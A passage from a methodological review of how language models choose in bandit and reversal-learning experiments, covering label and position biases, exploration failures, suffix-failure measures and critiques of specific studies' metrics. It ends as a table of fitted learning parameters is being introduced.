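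Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Randomness*, studied order with three options, using rock-paper-scissors. Against an unpredictable opponent, all three moves are worth the same. Twenty models each played 100 separate games, and the prompt asked them to work out the game's equilibrium before choosing a move. All of them correctly answered that a player should choose each move a third of the time, but most chose one move much more often than the others. Guo and colleagues measured the imbalance on a scale from 0 for an even split to 0.667 for a player who always makes the same move. Qwen-2.5-Max scored 0.667, and GPT-4-turbo scored lowest, at 0.107. A player choosing each move with equal probability would average about 0.06 over 100 games.

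Guo and colleagues call this a gap between models' knowledge and their actions. That seems too strong, because the prompt called for one exact action and included no instruction to randomise. Always choosing rock is no disadvantage in a single game against an opponent who hasn't seen the other games. The results are better evidence of which answer a model gives when there is no reason to prefer any.

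When Guo and colleagues listed rock, paper and scissors in all six possible orders, 11 of the 20 models favoured rock in every order, so the word itself affected their choices. Qwen-2.5-Max mostly picked whichever move was in the middle. GPT-4.5-preview tended to pick the move that beats the first one listed. When rock came first, for example, it picked paper in about 70% of games. Separate averages for position and label would not show this pattern, because the model's choice depended on the combination of the two.

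Guo and colleagues then replaced the moves with random ten-letter strings and retested four models. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 tended to choose the first string, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 tended to choose the middle one. With five strings, DeepSeek-R1 chose the first 57% of the time and the last 41% of the time, though the published results for these longer lists cover only one order. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model choosing among images also continued to favour the first one after arbitrary codes replaced the letters A to D. It picked the first image in 51.8% of calls, compared with the 27.8% expected if it had chosen evenly.

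Neither study supports the idea that label effects arise because models favour words that are common in their training text. "Paper" was more common than "rock" in every text collection that Guo and colleagues checked, and the more common word won only 19 of Alonso's 30 pairs.

These biases matter most when the options are nearly equal. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that position bias in its choice problems was concentrated where the two options had similar value. A logistic choice rule predicts the same pattern. Adding 1 to the log-odds of the first arm raises its share from 50% to 73% if the arms are otherwise equal, but only from 95% to 98% if the model already favours it strongly. Subtracting the 23-point shift seen with equal payoffs from the results of a condition with unequal payoffs would therefore be a mistake.

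### Labels that suggest a payoff

Unlike K and M, some labels suggest which box is better. Austin and colleagues tested how far such labels could override payoffs. Their three arms gave 75, 50 and 25 points on average, and in the main comparison they gave exactly those amounts every time. One set of labels was "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". "Highest" labelled the best arm in the helpful condition and the worst arm in the misleading condition. The program shuffled the order of the arms at the start of each run.

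The table gives their scaled regret (0 is best, 1 is worst) when the prompt described the task as a bandit. Choosing at random gives 0.5.

| Model | "Highest" on the best arm | "Highest" on the worst arm | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

In the clothing story, OLMo's regret with the misleading labels was 1.00, which means it chose the worst arm on every trial. Starting with an arm called "Highest" is reasonable, but staying with it is harder to defend, since one try of another arm would have revealed a higher reward. Misleading labels also had an effect when they were adjectives such as "phenomenal" and "repulsive", which are less informative about rewards. With these adjectives, Qwen's regret in the bandit story rose from 0.09 with helpful labels to 0.29 with misleading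 ones. Gemini's stayed at 0.15 in that story, but it rose from 0.07 to 0.56 in the clothing story, where the labels drew on general knowledge.

Austin and colleagues forced the first choice onto the arm with the attractive label and varied its reward. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to try another arm next if the reward was negative. They may treat any positive number as a good result, which would help explain why they kept choosing the worst arm when it gave 25 points on every trial. A warning in the prompt that labels might mislead tended to increase exploration only slightly, while adding an instruction to explore increased it a lot. With ten runs per condition, differences as large as 0.00 against 0.79 are convincing, but the smaller ones may be due to chance.

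### Copying earlier answers

A model may also continue the pattern of its own past choices regardless of the rewards. Binz and Schulz suspected this when GPT-3 favoured the arm it had seen more often. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested it directly on three sizes of Gemma2, an open model from Google. They generated 2 to 10 trials of a ten-armed bandit by choosing arms at random, then repeated the last choice in the record up to 100 times and calculated how likely the model was to choose each arm next.

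The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, copied the most frequent arm in the record 96% of the time. Schmied and colleagues counted a choice as copying only if another arm in the record had done better. The 27-billion-parameter model copied 14% of the time, and mostly chose the arm with the best results so far. Extra training that rewarded good bandit play reduced copying in the smallest model but didn't eliminate it when the record contained many repetitions. These models date from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

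Researchers can test whether the record causes a model to stick to its past choices by removing the record. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a model chose which candidates to test next and could consult a statistical tool. When the researchers removed the list of past results from the prompt but kept the tool, the model's choices became about as exploratory as those of Thompson sampling. The effect on performance was mixed, perhaps because staying close to earlier candidates helps on some problems. In a bandit without such a tool, however, removing the record also hides the payoffs from the model.

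The alternative is to keep the record but pick the arm on each past trial by coin toss. The program draws the payoffs as usual, and the model makes only the next choice. When a model makes all the choices itself, the record can fill up with K because K won early, because the model favours that label or because it is copying its earlier choices. With coin tosses, the past choices depend on neither the payoffs nor the model's biases.

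Suppose an experimenter writes 400 such histories of ten trials each, with equal payoffs, and the model repeats the last choice 80% of the time after a win and 60% of the time after a loss. The 20-point gap shows that the model responds to the latest payoff. But a model that only learned from payoffs would repeat a losing choice slightly less than half the time, so the 60% suggests that it is also copying. A bias toward the label K wouldn't explain this. K and M each come last in about half of the histories, so the bias would raise the rate of repeating K and lower the rate of repeating M, and the two changes would roughly cancel out.

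The experimenter can also write histories in which copying and learning favour different arms. If K has two wins in seven tries and M has two wins in three, a model that copies the more frequent choice should pick K, and one that follows the average payoff should pick M. Swapping the labels and the order in half of the prompts keeps a bias towards K or the arm listed first from being mistaken for copying.

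## Arms that pay differently: does the model try them and settle on the better one?

When one arm pays more on average than the others and the averages stay fixed, that arm is the right one to settle on. A successful model tries the arms, goes back to the promising ones until it has enough evidence, and then takes the best arm on nearly every remaining trial. A model can fail by settling too early, abandoning the best arm after a few unlucky payoffs and never returning to it. It can also fail by never settling, and keep choosing arms that have clearly done worse.

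### Four measures

Let a* be the best arm and n(a) the number of trials on which the model chooses arm a.

- **Share of best-arm choices:** n(a*) / T.
- **Regret:** the expected reward lost, as defined earlier. If all the other arms pay the same, this is simply Δ × (T − n(a*)), where Δ is the gap between the best arm's mean reward and theirs.
- **Suffix failure frequency at trial t:** the number of runs in which the model never chooses a* from trial t to trial T, divided by the number of runs.
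- **K times the share of the least-chosen arm:** K × (the smallest n(a)) / T, averaged over runs. It is 0 if the model never tries some arm and 1 if it chooses all arms equally often.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues introduced the last two measures, and they count suffix failures from the halfway point, t = T/2. The table shows all four measures for invented runs of 100 trials, in which one arm has a mean reward of 0.6 and the other four have a mean reward of 0.4.

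| What the model does | Best-arm share | Regret | Suffix failure | K × least share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries each arm once, then stays with the best | 96% | 0.8 | No | 0.05 |
| Tries each arm once, then stays with a poorer one | 1% | 19.8 | Yes | 0.05 |
| Takes the five arms in turn | 20% | 16 | No | 1.00 |
| Takes the best arm 64 times, in both halves, and the others 14, 9, 7 and 6 times | 64% | 7.2 | No | 0.30 |

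The best and the worst of these runs have the same K × least share, so a low value is good only if suffix failures are also rare. A model that chooses at random scores about 0.74 rather than 1, because chance usually leaves one arm with only about 15 of the 100 choices.

### GPT-4 on five buttons

Krishnamurthy and colleagues used the payoffs in the table for their main task, called the hard instance. In each of 100 rounds, the model pressed one of five coloured buttons, and the prompt included the number of rounds. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, all from 2023. The basic prompt gave the raw history and asked for a colour with no explanation. Variants added a hint about exploring, replaced the history with averages, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or asked for a probability distribution over the buttons. Another set of prompts replaced the buttons with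 advertisements.

The table shows four of the ten GPT-4 set-ups, with 10 runs each, and three algorithms, with 1,000 runs each. On the reward scale, 0 is the expected result of always choosing a poorer arm, and 1 is the expected result of always choosing the best arm. A greedy choice takes the arm with the highest average reward so far.

| Chooser | Median reward | Suffix failures | K × least share | Greedy choices |
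|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with averages | 0.60 | 60% | 0.07 | 99% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, stating a distribution | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
| GPT-4 with hint, averages and reasoning | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |

In five of ten runs with the basic prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of the run (a "suffix failure"). In most of the other runs, it pressed that button almost every time. A longer test with 20 runs of 500 trials showed the same split, with suffix failures in more than 60% of runs. In this longer test, GPT-4's average reward fell well behind that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

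Greedy fails this way in 48% of runs. The best button loses on its first try with probability 0.4, and at least one of the other four wins on its first try with probability 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87. Both happen in 35% of runs, and greedy then never returns to the best button. In the remaining failures, the best button falls behind a little later.

When GPT-4 stated a distribution and the program drew the choice from it, suffix failures disappeared, but GPT-4 never settled on an arm. Its K × least share was well above either successful algorithm's. In a check with 20 runs of 200 trials, this value didn't decline during the run, whereas the algorithms' values did.

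Only the last set-up in the table avoided both kinds of failure. It gave the averages, asked for step-by-step reasoning twice, and included what Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a suggestive hint. In the prompt they print, the hint tells the model that it is "a bandit algorithm". The hint may have worked by naming a familiar problem, as it seemed to for OLMo in the study by Austin and colleagues. Three of ten runs had suffix failures when the prompt asked for reasoning only once, compared with none of ten when it asked twice, but chance could easily produce that difference.

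GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse. In several set-ups GPT-3.5 had suffix failures in 85% of runs, and Llama 2's rate ranged from 50% to 100%.

### Why reward was not enough

The median rewards in the table would give a different ranking. GPT-4 with the basic prompt scored higher than UCB, and the set-up that succeeded scored lower than the one that failed half the time.

Luck explains much of this. UCB and greedy differ by 0.15 on the reward scale, or 3 points, which is less than the 5-point standard deviation of a single run's total. Even if behaviour didn't vary, the median of ten runs would have a standard error of about 2 points. The median is even less reliable when half of the runs score high and half score low, because one more run on either side can move it from one group to the other.

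Suffix failures are much easier to detect in a small sample than differences in reward. One would expect greedy to have five failures in ten runs, but the chance of UCB having that many is less than one in a million. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used these substitute measures because they couldn't run enough queries for the rewards to separate good methods from bad ones. More trials per run would also have helped. A run stuck on a poorer button loses 20 points over 100 trials and 100 points over 500, while the standard deviation due to luck grows only from about 5 points to 11.

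A suffix failure isn't always a mistake, though. If an arm has lost several early tries and few trials remain, trying it again may not be worthwhile, and even UCB has suffix failures in 2% of runs. The measure is more convincing when the failure rate is far above that of a good algorithm on the same task. That comparison also depends on which algorithm is used. The UCB in this study used a bonus of √(1/n), about a third of the textbook bonus for 100 trials, because the smaller bonus tends to work better in practice.

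### What the record did for GPT-4

The column of greedy choices shows that similar failure rates can have different causes. When GPT-4 was given averages, it took the leading button 99% of the time. It used the payoffs but didn't go back to buttons that had started badly. With the raw history, it took the leading button on only 52% of trials and still got stuck about as often, so greedy choices can't explain those runs. GPT-4 may have miscalculated the averages or repeated its earlier choices.

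To test whether the summary was essential, Krishnamurthy and colleagues compared the successful prompt with a version that gave the raw history instead, using 40 runs of 200 trials for each. Suffix failures occurred in one run with the summary (3%) and five with the raw history (12%). The researchers describe the two behaviours as fundamentally different, but the counts alone don't establish this, because a difference at least that large would arise about one time in five if both prompts had the same failure rate. Five failures in 40 runs is still far more than expected at UCB's 2% rate. The raw-history version had the higher median reward, 0.65 against 0.54, so an experimenter who judged by reward would have picked it over the summary version.

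Other evidence suggests that processing the record helps. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report that Park and colleagues later got both GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o to succeed on the same five-arm task. Their prompt asked for reasoning and a distribution, and it gave the payoffs in importance-weighted form, which divides each payoff by the probability of the choice that produced it. Without the weighting, GPT-4 spread its choices more evenly and GPT-4o had suffix failures. The finding that only one set-up worked therefore applies to the prompts in the original study, not to GPT-4 in general.

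Asking a model for one choice after a fixed history takes less compute than a full run, but it worked poorly when Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried it on GPT-3.5. They used 50 histories of 30 trials from each of three sources and checked whether the model picked the leading arm or the least-tried one. UCB picked the least-tried arm in 46% of histories that came from random choices, but in 9% of those that came from its own choices. Two of the GPT-3.5 set-ups fell within the range of the good algorithms on this test, yet had many suffix failures in full runs. A model's response to a fixed history is therefore hard to judge without comparing it with an algorithm's response to the same history, and even then it may not predict what the model does over 100 trials.

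### Testing exploitation and exploration separately

A model may fail a bandit task because it can't identify the best arm from its past results, or because it didn't collect useful results. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested these abilities separately. The latest version of their paper covers models up to GPT-5.2.

In the exploitation puzzles, the model was given a complete, prewritten record of a five-armed bandit in which every arm had been tried equally often, and was asked which arm had the highest average reward. The best arm's true mean exceeded the others' by 0 to 0.5, and there were 100 puzzles for each record length. GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model, solved every puzzle. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did poorly, and their performance tended to fall as the records got longer or the two highest averages got closer.

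Harris and Slivkins regard this as a partial explanation for the earlier failures, and it fits GPT-4's low rate of greedy choices with a raw history. It doesn't explain why GPT-4 got stuck when the prompt gave the averages, because there was nothing left to calculate. GPT-5-mini's perfect result shows that the model can read a record in which every arm was tried equally often, but not that it would try every arm often enough when making the choices itself.

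The newer models had more trouble when each arm's payoff also depended on a context. In one version, the context was two numbers on a screen, and the model had to work out from past rounds which of two buttons suited the current numbers. GPT-5 models did better than GPT-4 models of similar size but worse than a simple linear regression, which had an advantage because the payoffs were linear. In another version, the contexts were descriptions of objects or animals in a room, and the payoffs weren't linear. Regression found the best action only 70% of the time there but still clearly beat GPT-5.2.

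Letting GPT-4 run Python code on the numerical version raised its performance above GPT-5.2's. It also raised the experiment's cost from a few dollars to about $70 and its duration from under five minutes to more than six hours.

To test exploration, Harris and Slivkins gave models a very large set of arms and asked for a short list of candidates. An ordinary UCB algorithm then chose among those candidates in each round. In one task, the arms were 1,682 films and the payoffs came from the ratings of one of 943 users. Over 1,000 rounds, UCB collected about 735 points with ten films proposed by Mistral-7B, about 672 with ten from Qwen-2.5, and 570 with ten random films. With 19 films, each model's list gave about 675 points, against 617 for one random film from each genre.

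The paper concludes that language models are useful for exploration, but this kind of exploration takes a different ability from the one GPT-4 lacked on the five buttons. A model can propose good films because it learned something about films in training, but that knowledge doesn't help it decide whether to try a blue button again after two losses.

### Gathering evidence and using it

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated the same two steps but let the model collect its own evidence. Each game had four buttons. One showed red 90% of the time, and the other three showed red or green equally often. The player sampled buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with zero to three buttons unavailable on each round, and then had to name the biased one. Samples earned no reward, so this wasn't a standard bandit. Forty-six people played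 100 games each, and every model played at least 1,400 games in each condition.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that each button is the biased one. All four start at 0.25. If button A shows red, its probability rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.375, and a second red raises it to 0.52. If its first result is green instead, its probability falls to 0.06. The best policy in this game is to sample the most probable available button at each step, then name the most probable button at the end. That policy succeeds in 67.8% of games, while guessing succeeds in 25%.

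Guiomar and colleagues divided the shortfall from this optimum into two parts:

Sampling loss = optimal success − success of perfect final answers based on the player's own samples.

Inference loss = success of perfect final answers based on those samples − the player's actual success.

People succeeded in about 61% of games, roughly the same as the best models, including GPT-5 mini, but the success rate alone doesn't show that people and models lost accuracy at different stages. People had a sampling loss of 1.5 percentage points and an inference loss of 5.8, so they gathered good evidence but lost accuracy in the final answer. With extended reasoning, eight models had average losses of 5.1 points in sampling and 2.9 in inference.

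More reasoning mainly improved the final answer. Compared with a low reasoning setting, it cut inference loss by 10.9 points and sampling loss by 3.0. At the low setting, the buttons GPT-5 sampled had an average probability of about 25% of being the biased one, as if it were sampling without regard to the evidence, and the button it named after 15 rounds had a probability of 52%. With extended reasoning, the two figures were 61% and 80%. The larger gain in final answers doesn't seem to come from more reasoning at that stage, because gpt-oss-20b, the only model whose reasoning length the study reports, wrote more during sampling than for the final answer.

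Every model had a higher sampling loss than people, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one condition. Part of the difference may come from the format, because models sometimes chose an unavailable button or gave an unusable reply, which the human version of the game didn't allow. The main result about reasoning held when games with invalid samples were left out, with inference loss still falling by 10.4 points and sampling loss by 3.9.

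GPT-5's weak sampling at the low setting is closer to never settling than to settling too early, so this result does not show that reasoning models explore too little. In this game, the best samples come from the leading candidate, and a player who spreads samples evenly does badly. In a bandit with suffix failures, by contrast, the model should have gone back to an arm that looked worse.

### Two good decks and one score

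Models can also do well when they have to collect evidence and earn rewards at the same time. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models with 120 people on the Iowa Gambling Task, a four-armed bandit that psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

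Each player chose among four decks of cards for 80 rounds. Decks A and B gave large rewards but even larger penalties in the long run, while C and D gave smaller rewards but were better overall. Penalties were frequent in A and C and rare in B and D. Li and colleagues replaced the decks with treasure chests and changed the payoffs to make the task harder to recognise. They told both people and models that some chests were worse than others and that they could win by avoiding the bad ones.

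The score was the share of choices from C and D minus the share from A and B. All five models scored significantly higher than people, and all except GPT-4o came close to UCB and epsilon-greedy. The models gave a reason before each choice and received a raw history, so they didn't need a summary to do well here. But the task was easier than the five-button task, because two of the four arms were good choices and the instructions warned about the others.

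This score can't show whether a model compared C with D. A model that found C early and never tried D would score nearly the maximum, and it would also have almost no regret, since the two decks had the same expected payoff. The choices themselves are more informative. In the last ten rounds, people chose C and D about equally often, while GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini favoured D, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 favoured C.

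Li and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive than people to how often penalties occur. They may be right, but three models favoured rare penalties while two favoured frequent ones. The study rotated the order of the options, which makes a simple position bias less likely, but early luck could still explain the differences. If a model stays with one deck for its last ten rounds, those ten choices provide little more evidence than one would, and a test that counts them separately can make a few lucky runs look like a preference.

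The learning model they fitted to the choices also needs careful interpretation. They report that all five language models had a higher "learning rate" than people. In their formula, this number is the fraction of a deck's old value that carries over to the next round, before the formula adds the latest payoff to the chosen deck. At 0.9, a payoff from ten rounds ago keeps 35% of its weight, and at 0.5 it keeps 0.1%. A higher number therefore means a longer memory, not a stronger reaction to one outcome as with α. The language models thus weighted old and new outcomes more evenly than people did, although the paper describes the opposite.

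The formula also adds payoffs up instead of averaging them, so a deck with positive payoffs gains value just because the player keeps choosing it. A habit of repeating choices could therefore look like a long memory for payoffs.

### High scores from poor strategies

A strategy with a known flaw can even get the best score. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also used an easy task with four buttons, one paying 0.75 on average and three paying 0.25. Over 1,000 runs, greedy had the highest median reward of the three algorithms, 0.92, against 0.88 for UCB and 0.84 for Thompson sampling. Yet in 19% of its runs, greedy never chose the best button in the second half. The median doesn't reflect these failures because they affect fewer than half of the runs, and in the other runs greedy wastes almost no trials on poorer buttons.

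GPT-4 did well on this task too. In the buttons version, none of the nine set-ups, including the basic prompt, had a suffix failure, though each had only three runs. In most set-ups, GPT-4 chose greedily more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence that it could use clear differences in reward, but weak evidence that it would explore when the differences were small. The same caution applies to a study by Wu and colleagues in which, according to Krishnamurthy and colleagues, GPT-4 quickly settled on the better of two arms. The gap between those arms' average rewards was 0.6, three times the gap in the hard instance.

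A model can beat chance using only its latest outcome, without keeping track of averages, if it repeats its last choice after a win and switches after a loss. With two arms that win with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, this rule chooses the better arm 80% of the time in the long run. Its regret over 100 trials is about 12, compared with 30 for choosing at random. However, the model never settles on the better arm, because it switches away after every loss.

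With payoff probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the same rule picks the better arm 60% of the time from the second trial onwards. It stays with the better arm after a win and leaves the poorer arm after a loss, and each of these outcomes has a 60% chance when that arm is chosen. The rate therefore doesn't improve with experience, whereas a model that learned from all its payoffs would start near 50% and climb.

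A flat average of 60% could also come from a model that settles on one arm almost immediately and picks the better one in 60% of its runs. The two cases look the same in average share, average regret and a plot of best-arm choices over time, but they differ in the best-arm shares of individual runs. Under the win-and-repeat rule, most 100-trial runs have a share between 50% and 70%, while under early settling nearly every run is close to 0% or 100%.

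## Payoffs that reverse: does the model change its choice?

A model that keeps choosing the better arm may have learned from the payoffs, or it may have started there out of habit and stayed. In another part of the fixed-payoff study by Wang and colleagues, Planet X paid 75% of the time and Planet Y 25%. Under the strictest sampling settings, DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 chose X on 95% to 98% of trials. But the models also tended to start with X when the planets paid the same, so choosing X out of habit would have scored almost as well as learning.

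To test whether a model repeats a choice out of habit or because of its payoffs, the experimenter swaps the payoffs partway through the run without telling the model. A model that follows payoffs should switch arms, while one acting out of habit will stay on its old arm. Payoffs can also drift gradually, as in the four-armed task in the next section, but a sudden reversal gives a definite trial from which to measure the model's response.

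*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) warns that a summary of average rewards can hide a reversal. Suppose arm A has won 36 of 45 tries and then loses ten times in a row. Its average is still 0.65, far above the 0.20 of arm B, which has won once in five tries.

### What to measure around a reversal

Win-stay is the share of wins after which the chooser repeats its choice, and lose-shift is the share of losses after which it switches. Perseveration length is the number of trials in a row, starting at the reversal, on which the chooser keeps picking the formerly better arm. Post-reversal regret is its regret over a set number of trials after the reversal.

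The table compares four simple choosers when one arm wins 80% of the time and the other 20%. Apart from the first row, the figures are long-run averages with rare reversals.

| Chooser | Win-stay | Lose-shift | Repeats after a win minus repeats after a loss | Best-arm share before and after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100%, then 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 50%, then 50% |
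| Switches after every loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80%, then 80% |
| Switches after two losses in a row | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 91%, then 91% |

A win-stay rate of 1 doesn't show that a model is learning, because a model that always picks A also has a rate of 1. The difference between how often a model repeats its choice after a win and after a loss is more informative, because it is zero for any model that repeats equally often after both.

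Even this difference can mislead if one arm pays better throughout. Suppose a model picks A with probability 0.8 on every trial, whatever happened before. If A is the better arm, most wins come from A, and the model repeats its choice after 76% of wins but only 50% of losses. After a reversal, the two percentages swap. The false difference cancels out if the run has as many trials before the reversal as after it. Otherwise, the experimenter should calculate the difference separately for each arm.

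*Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* (Trepka, Spitmaan and colleagues, 2021) adds that lose-shift describes only a small part of behaviour when losses are rare. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Woo, Balaji and Soltani, 2025) combines the win-stay and lose-shift rates into one number, the mutual information between the last outcome and the decision to stay or switch. If a model wins half the time and repeats its choice after 95% of wins and 75% of losses, knowing the last outcome removes 0.06 bits of uncertainty about whether it will stay or switch, which is about a tenth of the total. Knowing the outcome removes no uncertainty for a model that always picks A, because that model never switches.

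### How soon a chooser should switch

*Revealing human sensitivity to a latent temporal structure of changes* explains that a single loss may mean that the payoffs have reversed, or only that the right choice was unlucky. Suppose A is certainly the better arm at first, and the payoffs have a 5% chance of reversing before each trial. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B is now better is 17% after one loss on A and 51% after a second loss in a row.

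Staying after one loss can therefore be correct. In the table, the chooser that waits for two losses has a lose-shift of only 0.24, but it does better than the one that switches after every loss. It usually leaves the wrong arm quickly, after 2.8 trials on average. A low lose-shift is a sign of rigidity only if the model also stays through a long series of losses.

A high win-stay rate can also reflect a mistake. *Reflection-Bench*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), includes a task in which one arm always wins, the other always loses, and the two swap every two trials in the easier version. A model that stays after each win and switches after each loss wins only half the time. To win every time, it has to recognise the pattern and leave an arm that has just won. The sixteen models tested, which included o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, had particular trouble with this task.

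### Three models and three hidden states

*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 at temperature 1. Each model played 200 runs of 250 trials on each of two schedules. On every trial it chose planet E or planet V and either gained or lost 100 coins. The prompt contained the full history, a warning that the better planet might change several times, and an instruction to answer with a single letter.

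The payoffs depended on which of three hidden states was active. In state 0, E won 80% of the time and V 20%. In state 1, both won 50% of the time. In state 2, V won 80% of the time and E 20%. Every run began in state 0.

A state ended when the model had chosen the target arm in at least 7 of its last 10 choices in that state, or after 16 trials. The target was the better arm, except in state 1, where the arms were equal and the target was the arm that had been worse in the most recent unequal state. The fixed schedule cycled through states 0, 1 and 2 in order, while the random schedule moved to either of the other two states with equal probability.

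To test for label and position bias, Wang and colleagues reversed the order in which the prompt named the planets and replaced the labels with X and Y or W and L. The learning curves stayed similar, so neither bias is likely to explain the results. The researchers did not vary the story or the wording of the instructions.

| Chooser and schedule | Lose-shift | Perseveration (trials) | Regret (coins) | Wins out of 250 |
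|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, fixed | 0.035 | 19.6 | 812 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, random | 0.038 | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, fixed | 0.235 | 7.2 | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, random | 0.210 | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2, fixed | 0.241 | 7.3 | 459 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2, random | 0.209 | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
| People | 0.495 | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

All three models repeated their choice after more than 93% of wins (win-stay). On the fixed schedule, DeepSeek also repeated its choice after 96.5% of losses, so its rates after wins and losses differed by at most 3.5 percentage points. For Gemini and GPT-5.2, the difference was about 17 to 24 points, so these models responded to losses. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models reinforce gains but react too little to losses, which describes DeepSeek much better than the other two.

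### A task that depends on the player

A state ends early when the model does well, so the models did not all face the same task. A model that quickly finds the target each time might go through 25 states in a run, while one that never meets the criterion goes through about 16.

The rule also penalises habits such as always choosing E. On the fixed schedule, a model that does this leaves state 0, where E is good, after 10 trials, or after 7 if the window of ten choices need not be full (the paper doesn't specify). It then spends 16 trials in each of the other states. On average, it wins only about 111 to 115 times in 250 trials, compared with 125 for choosing by coin toss and roughly 160 to 175 for a chooser that always knew the better arm.

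Wang and colleagues argue that rigid behaviour can coexist with a high total payoff, but the totals here are not high. The best model result, 136 wins, is closer to what choosing at random would earn than to what perfect knowledge would earn, and GPT-5.2 on the fixed schedule did worse than choosing at random.

DeepSeek's 84 wins are harder to explain. Each choice of the worse arm adds 60 coins to regret, so a regret of 812 means about 13.5 wrong choices per unequal state, out of at most 16. A model that never switched would be wrong in only half of these states and would average a regret of about 480, so ignoring losses cannot by itself explain DeepSeek's result. DeepSeek may have reacted so late that it often switched just before the payoffs changed back, but the averages cannot confirm this. Its regret of 460 on the random schedule is close to that of a model that never switches.

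Reversing the payoffs at preset trials would give every model the same task. *Reflection-Bench* does this in another of its tests, where the probabilities swap at the midpoint. But that test scores a model by comparing its recent share of choices with the arm's payoff probability. A model that always takes an arm with an 80% payoff probability scores lower than one that takes it on 80% of trials, even though the first model earns more.

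### How perseveration can outlast the state

A state lasted at most 16 trials, yet DeepSeek's mean perseveration was 27.4 on the random schedule. This is possible because the published formula counts trials until the model first leaves the old arm, so the count can continue through later states, including ones in which the old arm is better again.

If a model always chose E, the first count on the fixed schedule would begin at trial 27 and run to the end, a length of 224. Later arrivals in state 2 would add overlapping counts, and returns to state 0 would add zeros. The average would be about 65, assuming the window has to fill. So DeepSeek's averages of 19.6 and 27.4 are evidence of long stretches on one arm, but they don't measure how many mistakes it made after a typical reversal.

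*Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning in a proportion of individuals*, a study of people with psychosis, measures perseveration as the number of errors in the first six trials after a reversal. This limit keeps the score from growing with the length of the run, so a model that never switched would score 6.

The formula may also explain why perseveration rose on the random schedule while regret fell. On the fixed schedule, every new unequal state reverses the better arm. On the random schedule, the states can follow the order 0, 1, 0, so E is the better arm both before and after the tie. This happens in about a quarter of unequal states. A model that stays with E then has no regret, but its choices count as perseveration under the formula.

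If a model behaved the same on both schedules and made no errors in these extra states, its average regret would fall by 25%. Gemini's fell by 21% and GPT-5.2's by 20%. The extra states would also account for the observed rise in these two models' perseveration if the counts there averaged about 18 trials for Gemini and 22 for GPT-5.2, which is plausible for counts that continue into later states. DeepSeek's regret fell by 43%, and that drop needs some further explanation.

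Wang and colleagues instead suggest that the models become more committed when the environment is more volatile. But the better arm reverses less often on the random schedule, about once every two states, compared with twice every three states on the other schedule. Testing their explanation would require counting only true reversals and stopping each count at the end of the state.

### How people did on the task

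The human data come from *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues, 2023). The online task used the same three pairs of probabilities and the same rule for ending a state, and it had 250 trials. Its instructions gave a very similar warning about changes. People chose between a circle and a square, and each dollar gained or lost in the task changed their bonus by five cents. The description doesn't give the order of the states, so it isn't clear which of the two model schedules to compare it with.

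The people were also a selected group. Of the 154 who completed the first session, 64 returned five weeks later, and the analysis included 47 of them. Among other exclusions, Schaaf and colleagues dropped anyone who chose the better arm less than 55% of the time. DeepSeek's average run on the fixed schedule fell below that cutoff, but the model results include all runs. The models, however, had a written record of every outcome, while people had to rely on memory.

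People left the old arm much sooner than the models, but this gained them little. Their regret corresponds to 5.9 wrong choices per unequal state, compared with 6.7 for Gemini on the fixed schedule and 5.3 on the random one. Gemini's 136 wins on the random schedule nearly equal the human average of 137. People switched after about half of their losses (a lose-shift of 0.495), which makes them quick to leave good arms as well as poor ones, so this rate is useful for comparison but should not be treated as a target.

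### What the fitted parameters add

Wang and colleagues also fitted the learning model from the first section, with one learning rate for gains (α⁺) and another for losses (α⁻). They coded outcomes as +1 and −1. The table gives the estimates for the fixed schedule and for people. The last four columns give the probability of choosing E under those estimates, in an example where E starts with an estimated value of 0.8, V starts at 0, and E then loses repeatedly.

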